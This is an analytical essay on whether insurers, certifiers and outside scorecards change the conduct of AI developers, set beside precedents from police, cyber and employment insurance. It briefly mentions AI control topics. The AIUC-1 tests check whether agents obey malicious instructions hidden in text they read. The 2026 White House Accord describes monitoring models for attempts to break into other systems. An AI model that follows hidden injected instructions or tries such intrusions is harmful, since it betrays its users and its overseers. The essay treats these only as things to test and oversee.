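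Insurers also check whether police departments follow their own policies. *An Insurance-Based Typology of Police Misconduct* (Rappaport 2016) reports that auditors visit between twice a year and once every three years. They read police reports and internal-affairs files, and may go out on patrol. Departments on an insurer's watch list get more frequent visits.

If a town ignores the advice, its insurer can raise the price or withdraw cover. Rappaport found departments that had dismissed officers, and even chiefs, because an insurer demanded it. A few towns closed their police forces after losing their insurance, which no town would do for show. In St. Ann, Missouri, the town's insurance pool threatened to cancel its cover unless the police restricted car chases. City officials looked elsewhere and found that their costs would nearly double, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *What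 if Police Departments Can't Get Insurance?*

Insurers can influence police departments without improving policing. Maywood, California, solved its insurance problem by shutting its police department, but its former chief told Law360 in *When Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?* that this had not solved the city's problems with justice. Rappaport accepted in an interview with the University of Chicago Law School that there is too little data to prove that insurance reduces misconduct claims. There is some reason to expect that it does, because separate research has found that officers trained on simulators commit fewer unjustified shootings.

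Insurers also have little influence over very small towns, whose premiums are too low to pay for inspections. The insurers that take an active role may not be typical. Tim McAuliffe of Ironshore, a commercial insurer, told KPBS that the most he had generally seen companies do was hold a conference call with the police chief after an incident. Many towns instead belong to pools, in which local governments share the cost of claims. The LPE Project's *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform* reports that only about 30% of mid-sized cities buy their cover directly from commercial insurers.

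*Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight* (Clark, 2026) provides some of the first figures on police conduct. Vallejo, California, belonged to an insurance pool that charged members largely by the size of their payroll. In 2018, after expensive police settlements, the city switched to coverage with a much larger deductible and fast-rising premiums. Complaints from outside the department fell from 34 that year to 11 the next. The police also solved about 30 more violent crimes a month than Clark predicted they would have without the change, using a model built from other California agencies.

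Success at solving crimes does not measure police misconduct, as Clark acknowledges. The fall in complaints has no comparison group. Vallejo also appointed a risk manager and began to bear more of each loss itself. Even if the police did improve, it may have been because the city had less insurance, rather than because an insurer supervised it better.

### Insurance against hacking

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would improve computer security as they had improved fire safety by encouraging sprinklers. Insurers would see which defences had failed in past claims, offer discounts for better ones and update their terms every year, much faster than a government could. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff recount that the market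 grew, but insurers never delivered the discounts or a list of proven defences.

One reason was poor data. Companies left many attacks unreported, and hackers changed their methods, so last year's losses did not predict next year's well. Insurers also struggled to assess a customer's defences. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company could answer truthfully and still be exposed. For example, it might use multi-factor login but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore set prices by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid the same as before.

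Insurers might have learned more from the investigations that follow an attack, but lawyers often control these. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed companies' security teams, lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and brokers about this for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), according to Stewart Baker's *Cyberlaw Podcast* (2022). In an earlier essay (2022), the same researchers explained that a company that suspects an attack increasingly calls a lawyer before its insurer or a security firm. The lawyer then runs the response, partly because American law protects some communications with lawyers, and work done for a lawsuit, from disclosure.

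Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports that lawyers limit what employees and outside investigators write down in order to keep that protection. This gives people suing the company less to use against it, but it also gives the insurer less information about why the defences failed.

Heavy losses made insurers more demanding. In 2019 and 2020, cyber insurers faced an unexpected surge in claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They raised premiums sharply and have since converged on requiring multi-factor login. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with making it standard. That is plausible, but the article asserts it in passing, and companies had other reasons to adopt a well-known defence.

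The requirement changes the verdict only a little. After years of selling cover and a run of large losses, insurers seem to have helped spread one defence that experts already recommended. The hope in 2012 was that they would discover which defences worked and keep the list up to date. Insurers still have trouble checking what customers do. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never built a system for verifying defences, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Some insurers now use continuous scanning, which should narrow this gap. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat cyber insurers' record, but the AI market is young and there is little evidence yet on whether they are right.

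### Why some insurers ask for more than others

| Insurance | Information from past claims | Customer's alternatives | Information after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment practices | Claims are common | Many insurers, or no cover | Employer can consult lawyers whom the insurer pays |
| Directors and officers | Claims are only loosely tied to governance | Many insurers | Company chooses its lawyers and runs its defence |
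| Police: excessive force | Large claims arrive soon | Few and costly for a town with a bad record | Insurer's auditors can read police files |
| Police: wrongful conviction | Claims are rare and arrive years late | Few and costly for a town with a bad record | Evidence may be many years old |
| Cyber | Data are patchy and soon out of date | Insurers compete for a growing market | Victim's lawyers limit what investigators write |

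The two kinds of police claim are the best evidence that data affect what insurers do, because the insurers and customers are the same. Deaths at the hands of the police can cost several million dollars each and lead to claims quickly, and insurers work hard to prevent them. Wrongful convictions can be just as expensive, but the average exonerated prisoner has spent more than 13 years in prison, so these claims come much later. Rappaport notes that insurers could charge more to departments that do not video their interrogations, but knows of no insurer that does. Insurers also have little reason to prevent illegal street searches, however much data they have, because courts award hardly any money for them.

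Competition explains much of the rest. Assessing a customer's computers properly is expensive, and a cyber insurer that wants to grow can win business by skipping it. The ransomware losses probably weakened this competitive pressure for a while. Because so many insurers were losing money at once, a company that disliked one insurer's conditions would have struggled to find a more lenient one at the old price. That may be why insurers could insist on multi-factor login then but had not done so earlier.

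A customer's need for insurance gives an insurer power only if the customer cannot get it on easier terms elsewhere. Nearly all public companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, yet their insurers demand almost nothing. Employers can often do without employment practices liability insurance (EPLI), and the underwriters' workbook repeated an estimate that half of companies with more than 50 employees had none. A small town with a violent police force may be unable to pay a large judgment itself or to find another insurer, so it has to heed its insurer's demands.

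Lawyers' control of information is harder to overcome, because insurers gain from it. Rappaport points out that a police insurer may prefer that nobody discover the misconduct in a particular case, even though a habit of concealment leads to more misconduct and claims later. Cyber insurers face the same conflict. If they refused to cover a company unless it shared the full report on any attack, people suing the company might obtain the report too, and the insurer would have to pay if they won.

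## The market for AI insurance and what it has asked of developers

Insurers have so far put conditions mainly on companies that use AI or sell products built on it, rather than on frontier developers. A business that uses AI may lose its cover for AI-related losses or have to answer an underwriter's questions about how it uses AI. A smaller vendor that wants to sell an AI agent to a bank may pay for tests and a certificate. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models run many of these products, need more cover than any insurer sells and have enough money to go without it.

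### Exclusions and silence in ordinary policies

Most American commercial insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which pay when a business injures somebody, damages property or defames a competitor. *The coverage gap*, by AI Central, describes the two main forms. One removes cover for all these harms if generative AI causes them. The other removes cover only for harms from published content, such as defamation, so the insurer would still pay if a chatbot's installation guide led a customer to flood a kitchen.

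Insurers quickly got approval to use exclusions like these. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 of them across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, and CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests. But few insurers seem to have applied them yet. AIG, for example, adopts Verisk's forms automatically but has said it has no current plans to use the AI exclusion. W.R. Berkley has proposed much broader wording, which would bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a business could then lose its cover just because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

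In October 2026, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so its objection is unsurprising, but it can steer a lot of business away from insurers that exclude AI.

Aon, another large broker, estimates that policies neither expressly include nor exclude more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers currently cover. The industry calls this silent cover. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* gives the same figure for AI agents, taken from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Aon contributed to that report, so both figures may come from the same estimate.

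Silent cover gives a business little reason to be careful with AI, because the insurer will probably pay for the loss but has neither asked about AI nor charged for it. An exclusion restores that reason for a solvent business, which would have to pay for the loss itself. Insurers' retreat may therefore do some good, though the victims of a business that cannot pay will go without compensation. Many employers operate without insurance against their workers' lawsuits, so CSIS probably overstates the case when it argues that for many, perhaps most, businesses an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited".

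### Specialist cover and the AIUC-1 certificate

Some insurers now sell cover written for AI, but the limits are low and insurers ask applicants more questions than usual. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, has offered such a policy since 2018. It agrees an error rate with the customer and pays up to $50 million if the model does worse. Several start-ups work with Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors take on unusual risks. According to CSIS and *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape* (Lior, Madhok and Calam, 2025), one of these start-ups, Armilla, offers up to $25 million and examines a model's training data, testing and intended uses. Lior and colleagues spoke to people in the industry and found that large insurers were cautious and small ones more inventive.

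Underwriters are also starting to ask businesses that use AI for records of bias tests, rules on human review and the results of model evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). The insurer QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only for customers that can show they follow the Act's governance rules. The law already requires them to follow those rules, so QBE adds a check rather than a new standard. Its cover also softens the penalty, as employment insurers do when they cover punitive damages. Leading cyber insurers now expressly cover AI losses, but Infosecurity Magazine warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 of an AI claim.

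AIUC-1, the standard behind ElevenLabs' insurance, has the most detailed requirements, with more than 50 in six areas. Its technical tests check whether an agent makes false statements, uses tools without authorisation or obeys malicious instructions hidden in text it reads. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, other requirements cover access to customers' data, formal approval of decisions and plans for when the agent fails. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and an accredited auditor such as Schellman collects the other evidence once a year.

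Quarterly testing is a strength because a vendor can change its agent at any time. But the vendor decides which products to certify and, like the plants in Gujarat, chooses its own auditor. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* also warns that a vendor can meet some requirements on safety and on harm to society with documents alone. The certificate is therefore better evidence that a customer-service agent gives accurate answers than that nobody could misuse the agent for a cyberattack.

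AIUC's loss on a badly certified agent would depend on its share of the claim. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs said the certificate had allowed "leading insurers" to cover its agents, so those insurers would presumably bear at least part of any loss.

ElevenLabs is the only AIUC policyholder that CSIS names. ElevenLabs' announcement presents the certificate as a way to reassure large customers, not as the result of any change to its agents. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who have all worked for AIUC, go further in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, saying that smaller vendors need insurance to win contracts and must add the safeguards that insurers require. They name no vendor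 that has done so.

The claim is still plausible, because a vendor that fails a test while a bank is waiting for the certificate has a strong reason to fix the fault. AIUC could provide good evidence by publishing how often each agent failed the first and later tests, and what the vendor changed in between. It would also need to test similar agents from uncertified vendors, since many AI products improve over a year without certification.

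### Why the largest developers can do without insurers

OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic had agreed to pay five times that amount to settle a single copyright case, partly from its own funds. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal (in a report carried by Hindustan Times) that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

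Insurers keep the limits low partly because one fault in a popular model could harm thousands of their customers at once. An Aon executive has said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 claims from the same mistake. In the filing for its stock market listing in October 2026, Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

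A $300 million policy gives an insurer little influence over a large developer. In the earlier example of a $30 million precaution against a $2 billion loss, the insurer could profitably offer a discount of at most $6 million a year, and a solvent developer would take the precaution even without the discount.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also considered insuring themselves, for example through a captive (a subsidiary that insures its parent company). Google and Microsoft already use captives for some risks. Trout argues that a captive is not independent enough to be a real check on its owner. But self-insurance creates no moral hazard, because a developer that pays for its own losses keeps its full financial incentive to prevent the ones it can afford.

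Anthropic could not cover the largest losses itself. According to Zvi's reading of its filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it has about $131 billion on hand, though it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. The company could pay for something like the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost about $10 billion worldwide, but not for another pandemic. Trout cites an estimate that the last one cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

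Insurers might still influence developers through the developers' customers, but the contracts make this difficult. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a bank pays $2 million a year and loses $50 million because of a fault in the model, it can recover at most $2 million from OpenAI. The bank or its insurer bears the other $48 million, so OpenAI has much less reason to supply better models than the bank's insurer has to demand them.

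Customers have won better terms on copyright. Trout et al. recount that Microsoft promised in late 2023 to protect users of its Copilot assistant against copyright claims, and that OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months. Customers might demand the same protection for other harms if exclusions spread. But competition between developers produced the copyright promises, and CSIS reports that even large customers now accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few companies sell frontier models.

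Investors could also require developers to carry insurance. Insurers sell policies to the major developers partly to reassure investors and regulators, since even a small policy shows that an outsider has tested the product and will risk money on it. But investors do not seem to have made insurance a condition of investing so far. Anthropic's share offering reportedly attracted orders for six times the stock available, even though its filing warned about insurance.

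### Safety reports and executives' own insurance

The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested a way for insurers to put pressure on the people who run a developer rather than on the company. Under the voluntary White House accord, developers set up internal teams to monitor their progress (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). Sacks wrote that if someone reported a safety problem internally under the accord, a directors and officers (D&O) insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover. Executives might then have to pay for their own defence if shareholders sued.

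Suppose an executive's insurance doesn't cover lawsuits over faults the executive knew about before launch. If launching a model with a known fault carries a 10% chance of a lawsuit that would cost the executive $5 million, the expected cost of launching is $500,000. If delaying would cost the executive only a $200,000 bonus, an executive who has read a safety report describing the fault does better to delay. But the executive would do better still if nobody wrote the report, because the launch could then go ahead with the insurance in place.

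Sacks's suggestion would therefore encourage care only where executives cannot easily prevent or water down reports. Michigan's tank owners had a similar reason to hide leaks, but fines and inspections made that risky. AI developers can hide problems more easily. A manager can ask for a phone call instead of a memo, or have a lawyer commission the investigation, as companies do after cyberattacks. California's whistleblower protections help a little, but they do not require anyone to run a test that might reveal a problem.

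An insurer could reduce the problem by denying cover only if executives ignored a report of a fault. A company that fixed the fault, or delayed the launch until it had, would keep its insurance. Insurers would also need to require certain tests and records, so that a missing report counted against the company.

According to Help Net Security, what a company says about its AI governance when applying for insurance can become a warranty, a promise that lets the insurer deny a claim if it was untrue. A developer that says it tests every model before release therefore has a reason to do so, though the same risk gives it a reason to promise less.

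Insurers probably would not go this far voluntarily, since D&O insurers have asked for so little. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that AI exclusions will spread to these policies, and some may be absolute. Under an absolute exclusion, executives would gain nothing by suppressing a report, because they would have no cover for AI either way. But their insurer would have no reason to check on them, because it would no longer have money at stake.

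### Compulsory insurance, a mutual and a government backstop

Larger policies would give insurers more reason to supervise developers. The Institute for Law & AI has published two arguments for creating them. One, from AI Frontiers, is that compulsory liability insurance would be better than certifiers paid by developers. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory cover, modelled on the insurance for nuclear power.

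CSIS prefers licensed verification organisations, and replies that an insurer could rely on their findings and still have its own money at stake. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes these organisations, paid for the CSIS report. Insurance and licensed verification are compatible, but the insurer's financial stake is useful only if the insurer checks the verifier's work.

The shortage of cover would also limit what compulsory insurance could do. If a law required $10 billion of insurance tomorrow, developers could not buy it, and a requirement of $50 million would hardly affect them. The law would also have to stop a rich developer from meeting the requirement by insuring itself through a captive. Trout suggests that, if voluntary measures fail, the government could more or less force insurers to offer cover through a shared company. Trout also wants developers to be liable for certain catastrophes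 even if nobody can prove negligence, because otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for good lawyers than for better safeguards.

Trout's first choice is a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the developers would own together. Each developer would pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to check on them, much as nuclear operators check on each other through INPO. The mutual could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because its rivals would benefit too. US insurers are already exempt from much of antitrust law, but not from its ban on boycotts, so the mutual could charge a careless developer more but not arbitrarily exclude it.

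A mutual of a dozen developers would spread the cost of a catastrophe poorly, and because their models are similar, some may have the same fault at the same time. The developers would also run the mutual themselves. Trout points out that no single member would control the board, but this does not help if all the members want low premiums and easy inspections. The richest developers have the least reason to join because they can insure themselves. Trout therefore sees the threat of a compulsory scheme as what would make a mutual attractive.

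CSIS proposes a federal backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for losses too large even for a mutual. Under the Act, a nuclear operator's own cover pays first, then the other operators contribute, with the government as the final backstop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches an AI version, which CSIS describes as about $500 million of private cover followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. The table assumes that ten developers pay equal shares of a $20 billion fund after an accident, and that the developer that caused it has no further liability.

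| Loss | Private cover pays | Industry fund pays | Government pays | Share of the fund paid by the developer at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $0 | $0.95 billion |
| $60 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $39.5 billion | $2 billion |

The scheme would compensate victims whom a small developer could never pay. It would also give the other nine developers a reason to care about the tenth one's safety, since together they would stand to lose $18 billion. But a developer with $131 billion, which might otherwise have had to pay the whole $60 billion itself, would pay only $2 billion. The scheme could therefore make the richest developers less careful, unless it charged risky developers more or let the government recover its money from a negligent one.

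A developer that knows a government backstop will pay for the worst losses can take larger risks, and taxpayers carry those risks even in years without an accident. CSIS overlooks this when it argues that a backstop costs nothing if it never has to pay. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* itself warns that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy. Charging developers for the guarantee would help, but nobody yet knows what a fair price would be.

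CSIS acknowledges that the nuclear comparison also has limits. About a hundred American reactors are at known sites and have one regulator, but a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. A law would have to define when those losses count as one catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and settled only in 2024. CSIS therefore wants the government to collect data on AI incidents first and introduce the backstop later.

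Participants in a 2024 panel at RAND, a policy research institute, said that insurers could encourage care through their prices and by requiring documentation, testing and monitoring. The panel included an insurance trade association. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025), which summarizes the discussion, gives no example of an AI company that changed its practice. In a 2026 report quoted by Hindustan Times, RAND warned of a mismatch between the rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market.

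Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and specialist cover will grow. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on data, standards and monitoring. AIUC, which led that report, would be one of the companies selling this cover.

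Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about the supply of insurance, AI insurers may ask for as little as D&O insurers do. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that AI insurers will do better than cyber insurers did, want regulators to make companies report incidents in a standard form. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is a step in this direction. It gives frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Such reports would mainly help insurers price common failures.

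### The evidence on frontier developers

There is no evidence yet that an insurer has changed a frontier developer's conduct. CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States, so it would have good reason to mention such a case. It describes exclusions, small policies and ElevenLabs' certificate, but no frontier developer that added a safeguard, ran another test or delayed a model to get insured. The reports of OpenAI's $300 million policy give its size but not its conditions.

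Insurance contracts are usually private, so a developer may have agreed to changes at an insurer's request without anyone disclosing them. Expensive changes are unlikely because the coverage limits are low, but an insurer might have persuaded a developer to improve its records or repeat a test. Convincing evidence would be a record showing that an insurer found a specific fault and required a repair as a condition of cover, and that the developer then made a repair it had not already planned.

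## Outside scoring of AI companies against their commitments

Most of AI developers' safety promises are public, unlike insurance contracts, so researchers and campaigners can compare them with what the companies have published since. The scores are a good guide to which companies disclose evidence and which have weakened their policies, but they are much weaker evidence that a promise changed what a company did.

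### The 2023 White House commitments

The White House commitments of 2023 had eight parts, including promises to have experts attack the companies' models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

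The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. One indicator, for example, was simply whether a company protects children. Meta got that point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

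The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

| Commitment | Example of what earned a point | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and audio | Adding watermarks | 92% |
| Public reporting | Describing what a model can do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Advancing AI safety research | 55% |
| Sharing information | Joining a forum on safety standards | 53% |
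| Red-teaming | Having outside experts attack a model | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | Supporting AI education | 35% |
| Reports from outsiders | Paying people who find flaws in AI systems | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | Limiting which staff can reach them | 17% |

Each company could earn three points for protecting its weights. Of the 48 points available, the 16 companies earned eight, and 11 companies earned none. (The 17% counts Palantir as one of the 11. A chart in the same paper gives Palantir all three points, which would raise the average to 23%.)

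### How to read a zero and a high score

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, either because the company had published nothing or because its documents were too vague. Salesforce, for example, got no point because it cited its rewards for people who report security flaws without saying whether they covered AI systems. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but not publish how, because the details could help a thief. The 17% is therefore closer to a minimum, and the true share could be much higher.

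Secrecy is only a partial excuse, though, because at least one company documented each of the three security measures. The others could probably have disclosed more.

Some high scores are equally misleading. Half the companies got full marks for labelling the output of image and audio models, though they made no such models. That gave each of them four points, as many as Apple earned in total. All 16 got a point for belonging to a government consortium on AI safety.

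Even when a company earned a point for real work, the score does not show that its commitment caused the work. Every company described what its models could do, but most companies would do that anyway to sell a product. The automated part of the search went back to the start of 2023, so a company could get credit for something it did before it signed. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they were before signing, or any company that never signed, so nobody can use their data to estimate the effect of signing.

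The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The two-month head start probably made little difference by the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices fit the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

The study is best read as a record of what these companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Several have since rewritten their policies, and newer models have replaced the ones it covered. Wang and colleagues also make recommendations, which are less dated. They want future commitments to state what evidence would count as success, and they want companies to report what they did, so that readers can tell whether a company changed its behavior. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it took, but note that this does not prove the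 actions were enough.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including a promise to publish a frontier safety framework. Other companies joined later. This promise is easier to check than most of the White House commitments, because it is clear whether a company has published the document. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading these frameworks from A to F. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs, and 13 other companies had said they would do so by February 2025.

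Most companies that signed the Seoul commitments published a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted 12 published frameworks and six signatories without one, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The Seoul promise probably persuaded some companies to publish, although new laws in Europe and California were also starting to refer to such documents.

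Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI then rated the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework.

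The scores are low partly because the ideal is demanding, so the specific gaps are more useful than the totals. Seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention internal audits of AI risk. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed, and none said clearly how much risk it would accept. A lack of known methods cannot explain all of the shortfall, because a framework combining the best passage on each criterion from the 12 would score 54%.

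Rating the text of a policy is a good way to catch a company that closes the gap between policy and practice by promising less. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed it to letting outsiders test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework replaced several specific thresholds with vaguer ones and let the company consider competitors' risk levels when deciding whether to release a model. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the relevant criteria. They also rated an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced, so Anthropic's 34% score does not reflect the promises it dropped in February 2026.

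But this kind of rating scores promises without checking whether companies keep them, so a company that promises more will score higher even if it does less. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a summary of its test results, despite having committed to share them. Companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. That may be because a company that is not close to building a dangerous model gives up little by adopting strict rules for one.

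Raters reward firmly worded commitments, but these also carry a legal risk because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework.

### Scores for policies and scores for conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as policies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including test results, research papers and answers to a survey. Seven experts graded each company in six areas. The table shows three of these areas alongside SaferAI's scores. The first two score columns mostly concern the contents of a company's policy, and the last two are closer to its conduct.

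| Company | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety frameworks (Future of Life Institute) | Risk assessment (Future of Life Institute) | Current harms (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | D- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | F | C- |
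| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F | F |

All five companies with a framework got a better grade for risk assessment than any of the four without one. This could be because frameworks made companies test more, or because companies that already tested a lot were the ones that wrote frameworks. On current harms, however, Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework, did better than Meta and xAI, which have one. That is only a weak test of frameworks, which mainly concern catastrophes, but it shows that a company can be fairly careful about everyday harms without one. The Future of Life Institute thinks Chinese regulation largely explains Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings.

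The grades for policies also combine how detailed a policy is with how strong its commitments are. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B- in July 2026, although the company had weakened its central promise in between. The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause, and one recommendation was that Anthropic restore its pledge. But Anthropic's framework was comparatively detailed and included outside audits. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a change of one step between editions means little.

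The written findings are more informative than the grades. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already complained of a "persistent gap" between companies' published frameworks and their practices. According to the 2026 edition, five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe, but these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. There is strong evidence that companies weakened their pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. It is harder to tell whether their testing and safeguards also got worse.

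### New York's law on hiring tools

A promise may be no easier to score once it becomes a legal duty. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias. They must post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. A violation can cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. An employer with no audit report may not use such a tool at all, so these counts don't show that about 95% of the employers broke the law.

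An employer may also have decided that its tool falls outside the law, which covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Two employers can use the same software and have different duties because one gives the software's score more weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

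The published audits may not be typical either. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves a closer look. A tool that selects 30% of men and 21% of women, for example, has a ratio of 0.7. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a bad result could help someone sue the employer, so employers have a reason to publish only good audits.

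One employer reported that it had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. A count of audit reports would not show this change.

State officials later found that the city could not see much more than the students could. According to 100percentbronx (2025), a local blog that reposted the findings, the State Comptroller's audit concluded that the city had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose that they used AI. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible ones in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The audit covered the law's first two years, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to do better. (DCI sells bias audits,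 so it would gain from stricter enforcement.)

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign it.

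Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control in the Accord. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The Accord has no penalty for a company that does none of this.

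It also had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Target date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
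| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

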